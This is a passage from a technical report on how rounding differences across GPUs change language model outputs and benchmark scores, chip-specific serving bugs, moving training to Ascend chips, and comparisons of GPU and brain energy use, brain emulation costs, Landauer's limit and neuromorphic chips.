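The noise usually has no visible effect, because one token is far more probable than the others. It can change the output when two tokens are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' runs, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% as the next word and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding picks "know" in the first run and "have" in the second. Every later token depends on the text so far, so the rest of the two answers can differ completely.

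Cooper and colleagues worked out how often this should happen. They define the margin *g* as the difference between the scores of the top two tokens, which equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the margin differs by Δ between two chips, the choice can flip only when *g* is smaller than the size of Δ, and then only if the change goes in the right direction. That gives the probability *p* of a flip at any one token, and the probability that an answer of *L* tokens contains at least one:

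$$p = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{E}\big[P(g < |\Delta|)\big], \qquad P(\text{answers differ}) = 1 - (1-p)^L$$

In Cooper and colleagues' data, about 1% of tokens had a margin below 0.1, and the share shrank roughly in proportion for smaller margins. With 16-bit arithmetic, moving to another GPU typically changed the margin by 0.063. About 0.6% of tokens have margins small enough for a change of that size to flip them, and half of those flip. Over 1,000 tokens, the chance that the two answers differ somewhere is about 96%. With 32-bit arithmetic, the typical change was around 0.00002, and that chance falls to about 0.1%. These figures are rough, since the predictions Cooper and colleagues made from the formula were typically 1.5 times the rate they measured. More precision makes flips rarer, but no level of precision eliminates them unless the chips agree exactly.

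### How much do test scores change?

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Two were reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, and two were ordinary chat models. They ran each model on five tests of mathematics and programming under 12 configurations, one for each combination of two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They kept the weights, prompts and software the same and used greedy decoding. They then repeated everything at different precisions.

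The table gives the standard deviation of each model's accuracy across the 12 configurations, in percentage points. AIME'24 has 30 problems from an American mathematics competition, and MATH500 has 500 problems.

| Model | AIME'24, bfloat16 | AIME'24, 32-bit | MATH500, bfloat16 | MATH500, 32-bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
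| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The reasoning models varied most on AIME'24. This fits the formula above, because their answers are much longer. At 16 bits, all 30 of the first model's answers differed between configurations, and the first difference came after 46 tokens on average. The length of its answers to a given question typically had a standard deviation of about 9,000 tokens. At 32 bits, none of its answers differed.

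It is easy to misread the 9.15 as the gap between the best and the worst score. For 12 scores to have a standard deviation that large, the best and worst must be at least 17 points apart. That sounds alarming for anyone who compares models by their scores, but the size of the test explains much of it. With 30 questions, each one is worth 3.3 points. Suppose a model had an even chance on every question, and each configuration amounted to a fresh attempt. The standard deviation would be

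$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{30}} \approx 9.1\ \text{points}$$

which is almost exactly what Yuan and colleagues found. With 500 questions it would be 2.2 points. Real questions vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough comparison, but it suggests that changing the configuration was about as disruptive as asking the model to try again.

Another of their experiments supports this. They let the models choose tokens with some randomness, as chatbots normally do, and averaged many attempts at each question. With 16 attempts per AIME'24 question, the first model's 16-bit score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six configurations. With 64 attempts it was 0.4, less than the 0.7 they got at 32 bits, so the remaining variation was probably due to chance. The configurations differed in batch size and number of GPUs but not in GPU type, so this isn't a direct comparison of chips. Still,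 rounding seems to change which questions a model gets right on a particular run, with little effect on how many it gets right on average.

### Making chips agree

One remedy is to do everything in 32 bits, but Yuan and colleagues estimate that this doubles both memory and time. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and expands them to 32 just before each calculation. It uses 34% less memory than full 32-bit inference, and with it fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between configurations.

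Cooper and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with three models and four tests, adding the newer H100 to the A100 and L40S. At 16 bits, between 31% and 100% of answers differed between at least two of the GPUs, depending on the model and the test. LayerCast reduced this to 0.51% at most. Their own method fixes the order of the additions based only on the size of the calculation, so the order is the same on every chip. With this method, the layers that do most of the arithmetic gave bit-for-bit identical results on all three GPUs. One answer still differed across the 12 combinations of model and test, because of a tie caused by a part of the network that the method did not change.

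To get exact agreement, the method has to avoid the matrix units, because their rounding is undocumented. Those units are the H100's main advantage, and without them the L40S ran most layers faster than the H100, even though its memory is less than half as fast. The method was still between 1.17 and 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

A difference in prompts can be mistaken for an effect of the hardware. Llama 3.2's standard prompt includes the current date. When a set of tests in the same study ran past midnight, some GPUs received a different prompt from others, and up to 37.6% of answers differed for that reason alone.

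All of these chips come from Nvidia, and Cooper and colleagues describe exact agreement between manufacturers as an open problem. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, did include Huawei's Ascend 910, along with three Nvidia GPUs. They ran the same prompts 50 times on each chip next to changing sets of other prompts, and measured how much the token probabilities moved. The four chips were about equally noisy. Probabilities between 10% and 90% moved most, while those near 0 or 100% barely moved, because a small change δ in a token's score changes its probability *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)δ. That is 0.25δ for a probability of 50% and 0.01δ for one of 99%. The experiment compared each chip only with itself, however. Two chips could be equally noisy and still disagree with each other in some consistent way. (Analog chips add physical noise, which no fixed order of additions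 would remove.)

### Faults on one kind of chip

When rounding flips a near-tie, the model had given both tokens nearly the same probability, so the answer is usually still sensible. Bugs in the software for a particular chip can do much more damage. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* explained why some of Claude's answers had become worse that August. Anthropic runs Claude on Trainium, Nvidia GPUs and TPUs, and aims for the same quality on all of them. Two of the three problems affected only TPUs.

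One of these began in December 2024, when engineers noticed that Claude on TPUs sometimes dropped the most probable token. The model calculated its probabilities in 16 bits, but the TPU's vector processor works natively in 32. To save time, the compiler (the program that translates the model's code into instructions for the chip) converted some operations to 32 bits and left others at 16. The operations then gave different results for which token was most probable, and that token could be dropped from consideration. The engineers added a workaround.

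In late August 2025 Anthropic deployed what it thought was a proper fix and removed the workaround, which had been hiding a second fault. To find the most likely tokens quickly, Claude used an approximate search that was supposed to make mistakes only among very improbable tokens. A compiler bug could make the search miss the most likely token, but only with some model configurations and batch sizes. The fault came and went depending on which operations ran before or after the search, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same code gave correct results on CPUs. Anthropic confirmed that the bug had affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it had affected some requests to two other models. It switched to an exact search and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

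The other TPU problem was a wrong setting that Anthropic deployed on August 25. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious syntax error. The chips were not defective in either case.

The third problem was a routing error in which Anthropic's system sent some short requests to servers set up for very long ones. This affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour, so it probably accounts for many of the complaints. It isn't evidence about chips, because the hardware didn't cause it.

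Anthropic tests each change with benchmarks and safety evaluations, and tries it on a small group of users first. These checks missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. If it produces one wrong token in the middle of a calculation, it may correct the error and still reach the right answer. The evaluations were also too noisy to reveal a small drop in quality. User reports were confusing because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

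### Moving training to another chip

Numerical differences can do more harm in training, because they affect the weights and every later step builds on the result. *GLM-5* (2026), a technical report by a team at the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and Tsinghua University, describes an example from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and learns from the score of each attempt. One program generated the attempts and another calculated the changes to the weights. To save computation, the model attends only to the 2,048 earlier tokens that seem most relevant. When the team used fast routines that could select different tokens for the same input, performance collapsed after a few steps. A slightly slower routine that always gives the same result solved the problem. As a further safeguard, the team ignored any token whose probability differed by more than a factor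 of two between the two programs.

Engineers can nevertheless move the training of a very large model to unfamiliar hardware. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), by a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute, describes doing this with two DeepSeek-V4 models and Huawei's Ascend 910C chip. The team started with the finished weights that DeepSeek had released and trained all of them further on operations research, the mathematics of problems such as scheduling and delivery routes.

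The larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion weights. With openly available methods, the chips did useful arithmetic at only 11.67% of their peak speed. Communication between chips took up more than half of the running time. Another large share went to one part of the attention calculation, during which the arithmetic units were mostly idle because the chip was busy moving data. The team changed how they divided the model among the chips and used an AI agent to rewrite the slowest routines. One normalisation routine became 11.9 times as fast, while the main attention routines improved by only 9% to 24%. Altogether, the changes raised useful arithmetic to 34.22% of peak speed, so the same work needed about a third of the chip time on identical hardware.

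The training was stable. A run with the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 128 chips finished all 800 steps without an invalid number. The smaller model's average score on four operations research tests rose from 60.54% to 71.81%, and its scores on general tests changed by less than two points. The larger model's average, with four attempts per problem, rose from 70.16% to 77.33%. The team didn't repeat the training on Nvidia GPUs, so we can't tell from these results whether the Ascend chips made the models any worse. The run was also short, covering at most 0.84 billion tokens, whereas GLM-5's initial training took 28.5 trillion.

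Google trains Gemini from scratch on its own TPUs, and Huawei has trained its Pangu language models from scratch on its own Ascend chips. Neither had to move a model that someone else had designed for Nvidia's chips, which is difficult partly because a design that suits one chip may not suit another. According to *GLM-5*, DeepSeek chose the number of attention heads (units that each track a different kind of relation between tokens) in its V3 model to suit Nvidia's H800, and the same number is a poor choice for other hardware. The GLM-5 team used a third fewer heads and made each one larger, which reduced the computation needed to generate text without lowering the model's scores in their tests.

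### Which chips trained GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4?

Reuters, citing a company statement, wrote that Z.ai developed GLM-5 "using domestically manufactured chips for inference", which means running the finished model. Z.ai's own announcement also describes deploying GLM-5 on Chinese chips, which means the same thing. Many web pages claim that Z.ai trained the model on Ascend chips, which would make it a much stronger case. A Hugging Face post that is also titled *GLM-5* says no Nvidia hardware was involved and cites Reuters, but the Reuters statement about domestic chips covers only inference.

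The technical report doesn't support the claim either. It lists seven Chinese chip families to which the team adapted GLM-5, including Ascend, and describes work on everything from low-level routines to inference software. Two details suggest that the training used Nvidia GPUs. Some of the selection routines that failed during reinforcement learning were written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and *SLAI T-Rex* cites GLM-5 as an example of work that relies on CUDA or TPUs. Neither detail is proof, because some Chinese chips can run adapted CUDA code and the Shenzhen team may not have had inside knowledge. Z.ai probably used Nvidia hardware for at least part of the training, and there is no good evidence that it trained GLM-5 wholly on Ascend.

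Part of the confusion may come from another Z.ai model, GLM-Image. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Debuts First Major Model Trained Fully on Huawei's AI Chip* (2026) reports that Z.ai described that model as trained entirely on Ascend chips. For a later language model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the company's claim was again about inference. Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026) reports that Chinese chips handled every request during the model's test period. These reports fit Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), which described how Chinese chips had begun to run leading open models and developers were starting to train some models on them.

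The Shenzhen project shows that Ascend chips can train DeepSeek-V4 further, but not which chips DeepSeek used, because a file of weights contains no record of the hardware that produced it. Anyone with the file and enough chips can continue the training on a different kind of accelerator, which is why the project was possible.

### Safety tests on one chip and use on another

Moving a model from one kind of digital accelerator to another therefore seems to preserve its abilities but not its exact answers, and it takes a good deal of engineering. Some of that engineering only has to happen once. For example, *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration* (Chi and Xu, 2026) reports that Huawei has written a plug-in that connects its chips to vLLM, a widely used open-source inference program.

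A developer who tests a model's safety on one chip and then runs it on another therefore faces two risks, and rounding is the smaller. It probably doesn't make a model more or less dangerous on average, though these studies used questions about mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge, and none measured how often a model refuses harmful requests. But rounding does make any single answer weaker evidence of how the model will behave. A model that refuses a dangerous request once under greedy decoding might comply on another GPU, or on the same GPU at a busier time, if the choice between refusing and complying was close. Testers can deal with this by repeating the request many times and reporting how often the model refuses. Even then, rare failures are easy to miss on any chip. A model that gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 37% chance of giving none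 in 1,000 attempts.

Chip-specific faults are harder to detect, because repeating a test on the wrong chip will never reveal them. A safety evaluation of Claude on Nvidia GPUs could not have detected the compiler bug on TPUs. Even an evaluation on TPUs could have missed it if the batch size differed from the one users got. The same applies to open models, which many companies run on their own systems. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* notes that identical weights have performed differently across providers, and that differences in prompt templates, precision and serving software could explain this. A safety result is most reliable for the combination of weights, software, settings and chip that the testers used, so a developer who changes any of these should rerun at least the most important tests.

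## How do today's chips compare with the brain?

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, while an H100 GPU draws about 700. Watts only measure how fast a system uses energy, so this gap, often cited as proof that GPUs are hugely wasteful, means little without knowing how much each gets done in a second. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) compares the energy that brains and chips use, and finds that the GPU does well per word, moderately per operation and badly per lifetime of learning.

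### Energy per word

People in conversation speak at a median rate of about 200 words a minute. Dividing the brain's energy use by this rate gives

$$\frac{20\ \text{W} \times 60\ \text{s}}{200\ \text{words}} = 6\ \text{joules per word}$$

Olin-Ammentorp used public measurements of 12 language models running on the H100 or the newer B200, counting two tokens as one word. The models used clearly less energy per word than people did.

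The 6 joules also power sight, hearing, balance and the functions that keep the body alive. Olin-Ammentorp includes all of this because a brain can't switch it off. Counting only the parts that handle language would make the person look more efficient. Words are also a poor measure of work. A reasoning model may write thousands of hidden tokens before a short answer, and a person who thinks for ten minutes before speaking has used 12,000 joules. Still, the result shows that a busy GPU can produce ordinary text with no more energy than a speaker's brain uses, which refutes the simple argument from 20 watts.

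### Energy per operation

The second comparison doesn't involve language. Neurons signal to one another by brief electrical pulses, called spikes, and each spike travels to all of the neuron's synapses, its connections to other cells. The number of synaptic events per second is therefore the number of synapses multiplied by the average firing rate. Olin-Ammentorp uses 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 0.7 spikes a second, and divides by the brain's power:

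$$\frac{10^{14} \times 0.7}{20} = 3.5 \times 10^{12} \qquad\text{to}\qquad \frac{10^{15} \times 0.7}{20} = 3.5 \times 10^{13}$$

That is between 3.5 and 35 trillion synaptic events per joule. Most of the 170 AI accelerators in a survey he used fall below the lower figure, though some that calculate with 4-bit or 8-bit numbers approach or exceed it.

An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second at 700 watts, or 1.4 trillion per joule. Chip makers count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations, but one synaptic event corresponds to both, so the fairer figure is 0.7 trillion. By this measure, the brain is 5 to 50 times as efficient as an H100 at 16-bit precision. Real programs also run well below a chip's peak speed, as the Shenzhen team found on its Ascend chips.

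The weakest step is treating a synaptic event as one multiplication, which Olin-Ammentorp himself calls reductive. Synapses release their chemical signals partly at random, and their strength changes with recent use. Dendrites, the branches that receive the signals, also process them before they reach the cell body. Nobody knows how many multiplications a synaptic event is equivalent to, but if it were 100, the brain's lead over the H100 would be 500 to 5,000 times. On the other hand, neurons are noisy and often redundant, so a machine might be able to skip much of what they do.

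### Memory and batching

The brain has a clearer advantage in memory. Synapses vary in size, and measurements suggest that they come in about 26 distinguishable sizes, which corresponds to 4.7 bits each. Multiplying by the number of synapses gives

$$\frac{10^{14} \times 4.7}{8} \approx 59\ \text{terabytes} \qquad\text{to}\qquad \frac{10^{15} \times 4.7}{8} \approx 590\ \text{terabytes}$$

The largest accelerator in the survey holds 288 gigabytes. It would take about 740 to 7,400 H100s to match the storage capacity of the brain's synapses. That capacity may be much more than the brain actually stores, and the estimate counts only the information in a synapse's size. A large data centre has that much memory, but it is spread over thousands of chips that have to exchange data, while a synapse stores its strength where the brain uses it.

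GPUs can match the brain's energy per word despite this because of batching. Olin-Ammentorp approximates the energy per token as

$$E(b) \approx \frac{mb + k}{b} = m + \frac{k}{b}$$

where *b* is the number of requests in the batch, *k* the energy for loading the weights, which the whole batch shares, and *m* the extra energy that each request needs.

The 100-billion-weight model from the start of the report shows how much batch size matters. Two H100s need at least 15 milliseconds to read its weights. At full power they would use 21 joules in that time, or 42 joules per word for a single user, seven times the brain's figure. Reading the weights takes no longer for 100 users, so the energy used falls to about 0.4 joules per word. These numbers are rough, because chips that are waiting for memory draw less than full power and each conversation also needs its own memory. Still, the GPU's advantage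 depends on having many users at once, while the brain is efficient with a single stream of thought. A robot that runs its own model has only one user.

### The cost of learning

A human body uses about 100 watts. Olin-Ammentorp includes the whole body when estimating the energy a person uses to learn, since people use all of it to gather experience. Over 25 years that comes to about 22 megawatt-hours, roughly the energy needed to train a language model with 10 billion weights. Training the largest models takes thousands of megawatt-hours, dozens of times as much as the human total.

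However, a company can train a model once and then copy it, while every child has to learn from scratch. If 100 million people use a model that took one billion watt-hours to train, the training used 10 watt-hours per person. The brain's advantage is greater when knowledge has to change constantly. People can learn something from a single event and use it immediately. Standard training adjusts a model's weights over huge amounts of data, and Olin-Ammentorp finds no established method for picking out only the weights a new experience should affect. He concludes that engineers who want to learn from the brain should work on memory and learning, and leave more efficient multiplication to the chip industry, which is already pursuing it.

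### How much computation would match a brain?

So far the comparison has been about efficiency. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, asked how many operations a second would be enough for a computer to do any mental task that a human brain can do, given the right software. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods. He relied most on one that adds up the signalling between cells:

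1. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and its neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second.
2. Simple models of what one arriving spike does take about 1 operation. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case the truth is more complicated.
3. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. A separate allowance for how each of the 10¹¹ neurons decides whether to fire, at 100 to 1,000,000 operations a second, gives the same range.

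Carlsmith argues that learning probably fits within this range too, because many of its processes are slow. He also expects other signalling, such as slow chemical signals, to add little, even if it matters to what the brain does.

Another method starts from a computer program that does part of the brain's job. An image classifier that processes ten pictures a second, about as many as a person can recognise, needs about 10¹⁰ operations a second. Suppose this task uses 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's capacity, and that fully matching people at it would take 100 times as much computation. Matching the whole brain would then take 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second. Carlsmith calls these assumptions "very made-up". Estimates based on networks that predict the retina's output were higher, between 10¹⁶ and 10²⁰. The other two methods are based on the brain's internal communication and the physical limits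 on computing with 20 watts.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the brain, and put the chance that a computer needs more than 10²¹ at under 10%. An H100 performs almost exactly 10¹⁵, but has far less memory than the brain. Carlsmith stressed that having the hardware to run such a system is very different from knowing how to create or train it.

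His figures describe how much computation would be enough, and the minimum could be lower. He compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows that this many bricks can make a bridge but not how few would do. Language models give some support to the idea that less computation could be enough. A model with 100 billion weights that produces 200 words a minute needs about 1.3 × 10¹² operations a second, which is below the bottom of his range. Such a model can do a lot, though not everything a person can.

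Later work hasn't settled the number. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues) calls the hardware requirements for copying a brain "radically uncertain", because nobody knows which biological details a copy must include. It cites a 2008 estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom that runs from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations a second. That range is much wider than Carlsmith's, partly because Sandberg and Bostrom considered the harder task of *emulation*, which means reproducing the causes of the brain's behaviour at some chosen level of detail. Carlsmith considered only what it would take to match the brain's performance.

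### What simulations of nervous systems cost

Scientists have made a connectome of a fruit fly's brain, which is a map of every neuron and connection. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) describes a simplified version that ran on 12 of Intel's neuromorphic Loihi 2 chips. The model had about 140,000 neurons, and merging the synapses between each pair of neurons reduced 50 million synapses to about 15 million connections.

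The main difficulty was memory, because some neurons receive input from more than 10,000 others, while each small core on the chip has only 128 kilobytes for synapses. Many of the connections to a neuron have the same strength, so the team stored each strength once and let several senders share it. That reduced the largest number of stored inputs to 165.

They then timed how long the chips took to simulate one second of the fly's activity, and compared them with Brian 2, a standard simulator on conventional hardware. In the first row, the team stimulated about 20 sugar-sensing taste neurons, and only about 0.3% of the brain became active. In the other rows, every neuron fired at the stated average rate.

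| Activity | Brian 2 | Loihi 2 | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sugar test | 4.4 s | 0.054 s | 82× |
| 0.5 spikes a second | 10.1 s | 0.19 s | 54× |
| 5 spikes a second | 10.7 s | 0.95 s | 11× |
| 40 spikes a second | 14.0 s | 5.8 s | 2.4× |

Coarser time steps on Loihi 2 raised the speed-up in the sugar test to about 350 times. The chips gain most when few neurons are firing, because they do little work for the rest. Wang and colleagues measured time but not energy, and they didn't test a GPU.

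Simulating a fly connectome doesn't necessarily require neuromorphic chips. Ye (2026), in *FPGAFly*, ran a larger one, with 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections, on a single low-cost FPGA, a digital chip whose circuits users can rearrange after buying it. Simulating 100 milliseconds of fly activity took 87 milliseconds on average when the input was handwritten digits and 108 when it was continuously white. Memory was the obstacle here too, because the neurons' states needed 6.83 million bits and the chip's main block of fast memory holds 6.27 million. Ye therefore compressed each state from 41 bits to 24. Only 42% of the individual spikes then matched the uncompressed version exactly, but average firing rates and the network's 10,000 guesses at the digits hardly changed.

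GPUs have a good record on more regular networks. Wang and colleagues note that they did better than earlier neuromorphic systems on models whose parts are largely alike, as James Knight and Thomas Nowotny argued in 2018. NVIDIA's *Researchers Demo 'Almost-Unlimited Size' Brain Simulations Using GPUs* describes later work in which a desktop GPU simulated part of a macaque's visual cortex, with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion connections, in 35% less time than an earlier run on a supercomputer. Instead of storing the connections, the software generated them from a rule whenever a neuron fired. That doesn't work for a measured connectome, in which each connection is a separate piece of data that has to be stored.

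Newer neuromorphic hardware can run simulations much faster than a GPU, but getting data in and out may offset much of the gain. In *A Spiking Sequence Generator for Polar Trajectories on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026), a SpiNNaker2 chip ran each step 100 to 1,000 times as fast as a consumer CPU or GPU, but used 10 to 100 times as much energy to communicate with the rest of the system. The software wasn't fully optimised for any of the machines.

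Simulating larger brains takes supercomputers. Dueweke (2025) describes a detailed model of a whole mouse cortex, with almost 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, that ran on Japan's Fugaku. Futurism reports that researchers in Jülich, Germany, have shown that a network with as many neurons as the human cortex, about 20 billion, can run on the GPU-based supercomputer JUPITER. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a human-scale model that used 14,000 GPUs. All these models leave out a great deal, so the computing power they need isn't what a working copy of a brain would need.

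Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple model of a fly's brain fits on one GPU, a mouse's on a fairly small cluster, and a human's on a cluster close in size to the largest that AI companies use. They find that memory and the links between chips limit these simulations more than arithmetic does. Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives, as neuromorphic chips do, could reduce the computation by orders of magnitude. For now, a lack of data is a bigger problem than hardware, because researchers need both the wiring and the recorded activity of the same brain to tell whether a model behaves as it should, and they rarely have both.

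### Are GPUs the wrong shape for a brain?

*The Dimensionality Gap* (2026) argues that emulating a human brain on GPUs faces three barriers that bigger and better chips cannot overcome.

The first barrier comes from the flatness of chips. If you cut a three-dimensional block of *N* units in half, the cut is a surface, and the number of connections that can cross it grows as *N*^(2/3). In a flat sheet the cut is a line, and the number grows only as *N*^(1/2). The block's advantage therefore grows as *N*^(1/6), which is a factor of about 66 for 86 billion neurons. The paper gives 660 because of an arithmetic error. The calculation also treats the hardware as one flat chip, while a data centre has many chips, connected by cables in three dimensions.

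The second barrier is memory speed. With *N* neurons, *f* spikes a second, *F* targets per neuron and *b* bytes read or written per target, the hardware has to move

$$N f F b = 8.6 \times 10^{10} \times 1 \times 7{,}000 \times 8 \approx 4.8 \times 10^{15}\ \text{bytes per second}$$

Matching that would take 1,400 H100s running at top speed. But a neuron's targets are scattered across memory, and GPUs reach only 1% to 10% of their top speed on scattered data, so the real number would be between 14,000 and 140,000.

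The third barrier is energy, for which the paper estimates up to 6 megawatts. It assumes that an H100 performs 10¹³ operations a second, about a hundredth of the true figure, so it greatly overstates the energy used for arithmetic. Still, the total isn't absurd, because the 1,400 GPUs from the second barrier would together draw a megawatt, mostly while waiting for data.

These costs are large, but AI companies already pay similar ones. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has assembled a cluster of 100,000 H100s. The paper acknowledges that its barriers are minimum requirements, not proofs of impossibility, and that a big enough cluster could overcome them. Its argument also applies only to brain emulation. It doesn't claim that general intelligence requires copying the brain, and it leaves open whether language models will reach general intelligence on GPUs. The alternative it proposes, stacked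 neuromorphic chips with optical connections, doesn't exist yet.

Batching could also change these calculations. In a comment on *Brain Efficiency*, his blog post about the brain's hardware, Jacob Cannell estimates that 1,000 GPUs could run about 1,000 instances of a single brain-sized network. They would draw a megawatt in total, or a kilowatt per instance, which is ten times what a human body uses. This works for an ordinary neural network, whose instances can all use the same weights at once. Emulated brains would share less because their neurons would fire at different times.

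### Landauer's limit

Physics sets a minimum on the energy that some computations use. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least

$$E = k_B T \ln 2$$

as heat, where *T* is the absolute temperature and *k*_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The reason is that a bit could have been 0 or 1 before the erasure and is certain to be 0 after it. The disorder it loses has to go somewhere, and it goes into the surroundings as heat. Ordinary chips erase bits all the time, for example whenever they add two numbers and discard them.

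A perfect computer running on 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Today's multiplier designs erase hundreds of bits per operation, so Carlsmith puts their limit at about 10¹⁹ operations a second on the same power. That is 5 × 10¹⁷ operations per joule, roughly 350,000 times what an H100 achieves. In theory, then, digital arithmetic could become far more efficient without any change in how it works.

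It is far less certain how much of that room engineers can use. Until about 2006, smaller transistors needed proportionally less power, a pattern called Dennard scaling. Since it ended, according to *The Dimensionality Gap*, energy efficiency has improved by only 10% to 15% a year. By the paper's calculation, silicon would need about 40 years at 15% a year to close a 300-fold gap with the brain. But the 300 comes from the same mistaken figure for the H100. With the correct figure, the gap is about sevenfold and would take 14 years to close at that rate. Olin-Ammentorp extends the trend among AI accelerators and finds that a digital multiplication could use as little energy as a synaptic event within about a decade. However, some of the past gains came from using fewer bits per number, and chips that already work with 4 bits can't go much lower.

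### Is the brain close to the limit?

Cannell thinks the brain is already near the thermodynamic limit on energy efficiency. He was arguing against Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who had estimated that the brain is about a million times less efficient than the limit allows. Which of them is right affects how far AI hardware could overtake the brain, and so how quickly AI might improve once it reaches human level.

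*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* disputes Cannell's physics on three points, using electronvolts as the unit of energy. Landauer's minimum is about 0.02 electronvolts.

- **Reliability.** Cannell argues that a bit with so little energy would flip at random, and that a dependable one needs about 1 electronvolt. The critic replies that a bit may need that much energy to be stable, but a machine can recover most of it when erasing the bit.
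- **Analog signals.** Cannell estimates 6,000 electronvolts for an analog equivalent of an 8-bit multiplication. The critic puts the minimum for a digital one below 0.32 and points out that no law of physics requires the analog method.
- **Wiring.** Cannell argues that sending signals uses most of the energy anyway. The critic answers that moving a bit has no minimum cost, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data for nothing.

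Cannell replied to all three that he meant computers of the kind people know how to build. These don't recover the energy in their bits, and their wires lose energy as heat. He thinks light is too bulky for the short connections on a chip and superconductors are impractical. He accepted that he should have written "limits for conventional computation".

The critic is right about thermodynamics. Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith's employer, interviewed two experts who took the same view of the brain. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert expects neurons to be very far from the theoretical limits, because they use complicated machinery to send a single bit. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel, a physicist, thinks the brain's computation is very unlikely to come anywhere near Landauer's limit.

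Cannell's narrower claim about conventional computers is harder to judge. At 3.5 to 35 trillion events per joule, a synaptic event uses between 180,000 and 1.8 million electronvolts, which is 30 to 300 times his estimate for the multiplication. His case therefore rests mainly on the wiring, and on whether engineers can find a way to send signals over short distances using less energy. Physics alone can't answer that, because it depends on future inventions.

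Reversible computing is the most direct way around Landauer's limit. Reversible computers avoid erasing bits, so in principle they can use far less energy per operation. Michael Frank, who works on them, estimated in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020) that the field had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, compared with trillions for conventional computing.

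## Can neuromorphic chips run and train advanced AI?

Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by keeping memory beside the units that use it and by leaving most of those units idle until a signal arrives. Engineers have run a small language model on such chips and converted several larger models into a form that would suit them. However, nobody seems to have trained a language model with even a few hundred million weights on one.

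### How a spiking neuron works

In an ordinary neural network, every unit passes on a number each time the network runs. The units of a spiking neural network build up a charge over several time steps, and send a spike only when the charge reaches a threshold. The usual model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, describe a version that resets to zero after each spike, which amounts to

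$$v_t = \lambda\,(1 - s_{t-1})\,v_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad s_t = 1 \text{ if } v_t \ge \theta, \text{ otherwise } 0$$

where *v* is the charge, *λ* the share of it that survives from one step to the next, *x* the input, *θ* the threshold, and *s* shows whether the neuron fires. With *λ* = 0.8 and *θ* = 1, a few steps look like this:

| Step | Left over from the last step | Input | Charge | Spike? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
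| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | no |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.5 | 1.22 | yes |
| 4 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | no |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | no |

A steady input of 0.5 makes the neuron fire every third step, but one of 0.15 never makes it fire, because the leak keeps the charge below 0.75.

When a neuron fires, the chip looks up the weights of its connections and adds each one to the input of the neuron at the other end. It doesn't have to multiply, because a spike is either there or not. If the neuron stays silent, the chip doesn't fetch those weights. This is called event-driven processing.

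On a digital chip, a spike travels as a small packet of data that identifies its sender, rather than as a literal pulse, because the neurons share the chip's wires (Yousefzadeh, 2025, *From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays*). Each processing core can simulate many neurons in turn because electronics is much faster than nerve cells. Intel's Loihi 2 has 120 cores, each with its own memory and room for up to 8,192 neurons.

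### Why the savings depend on silence

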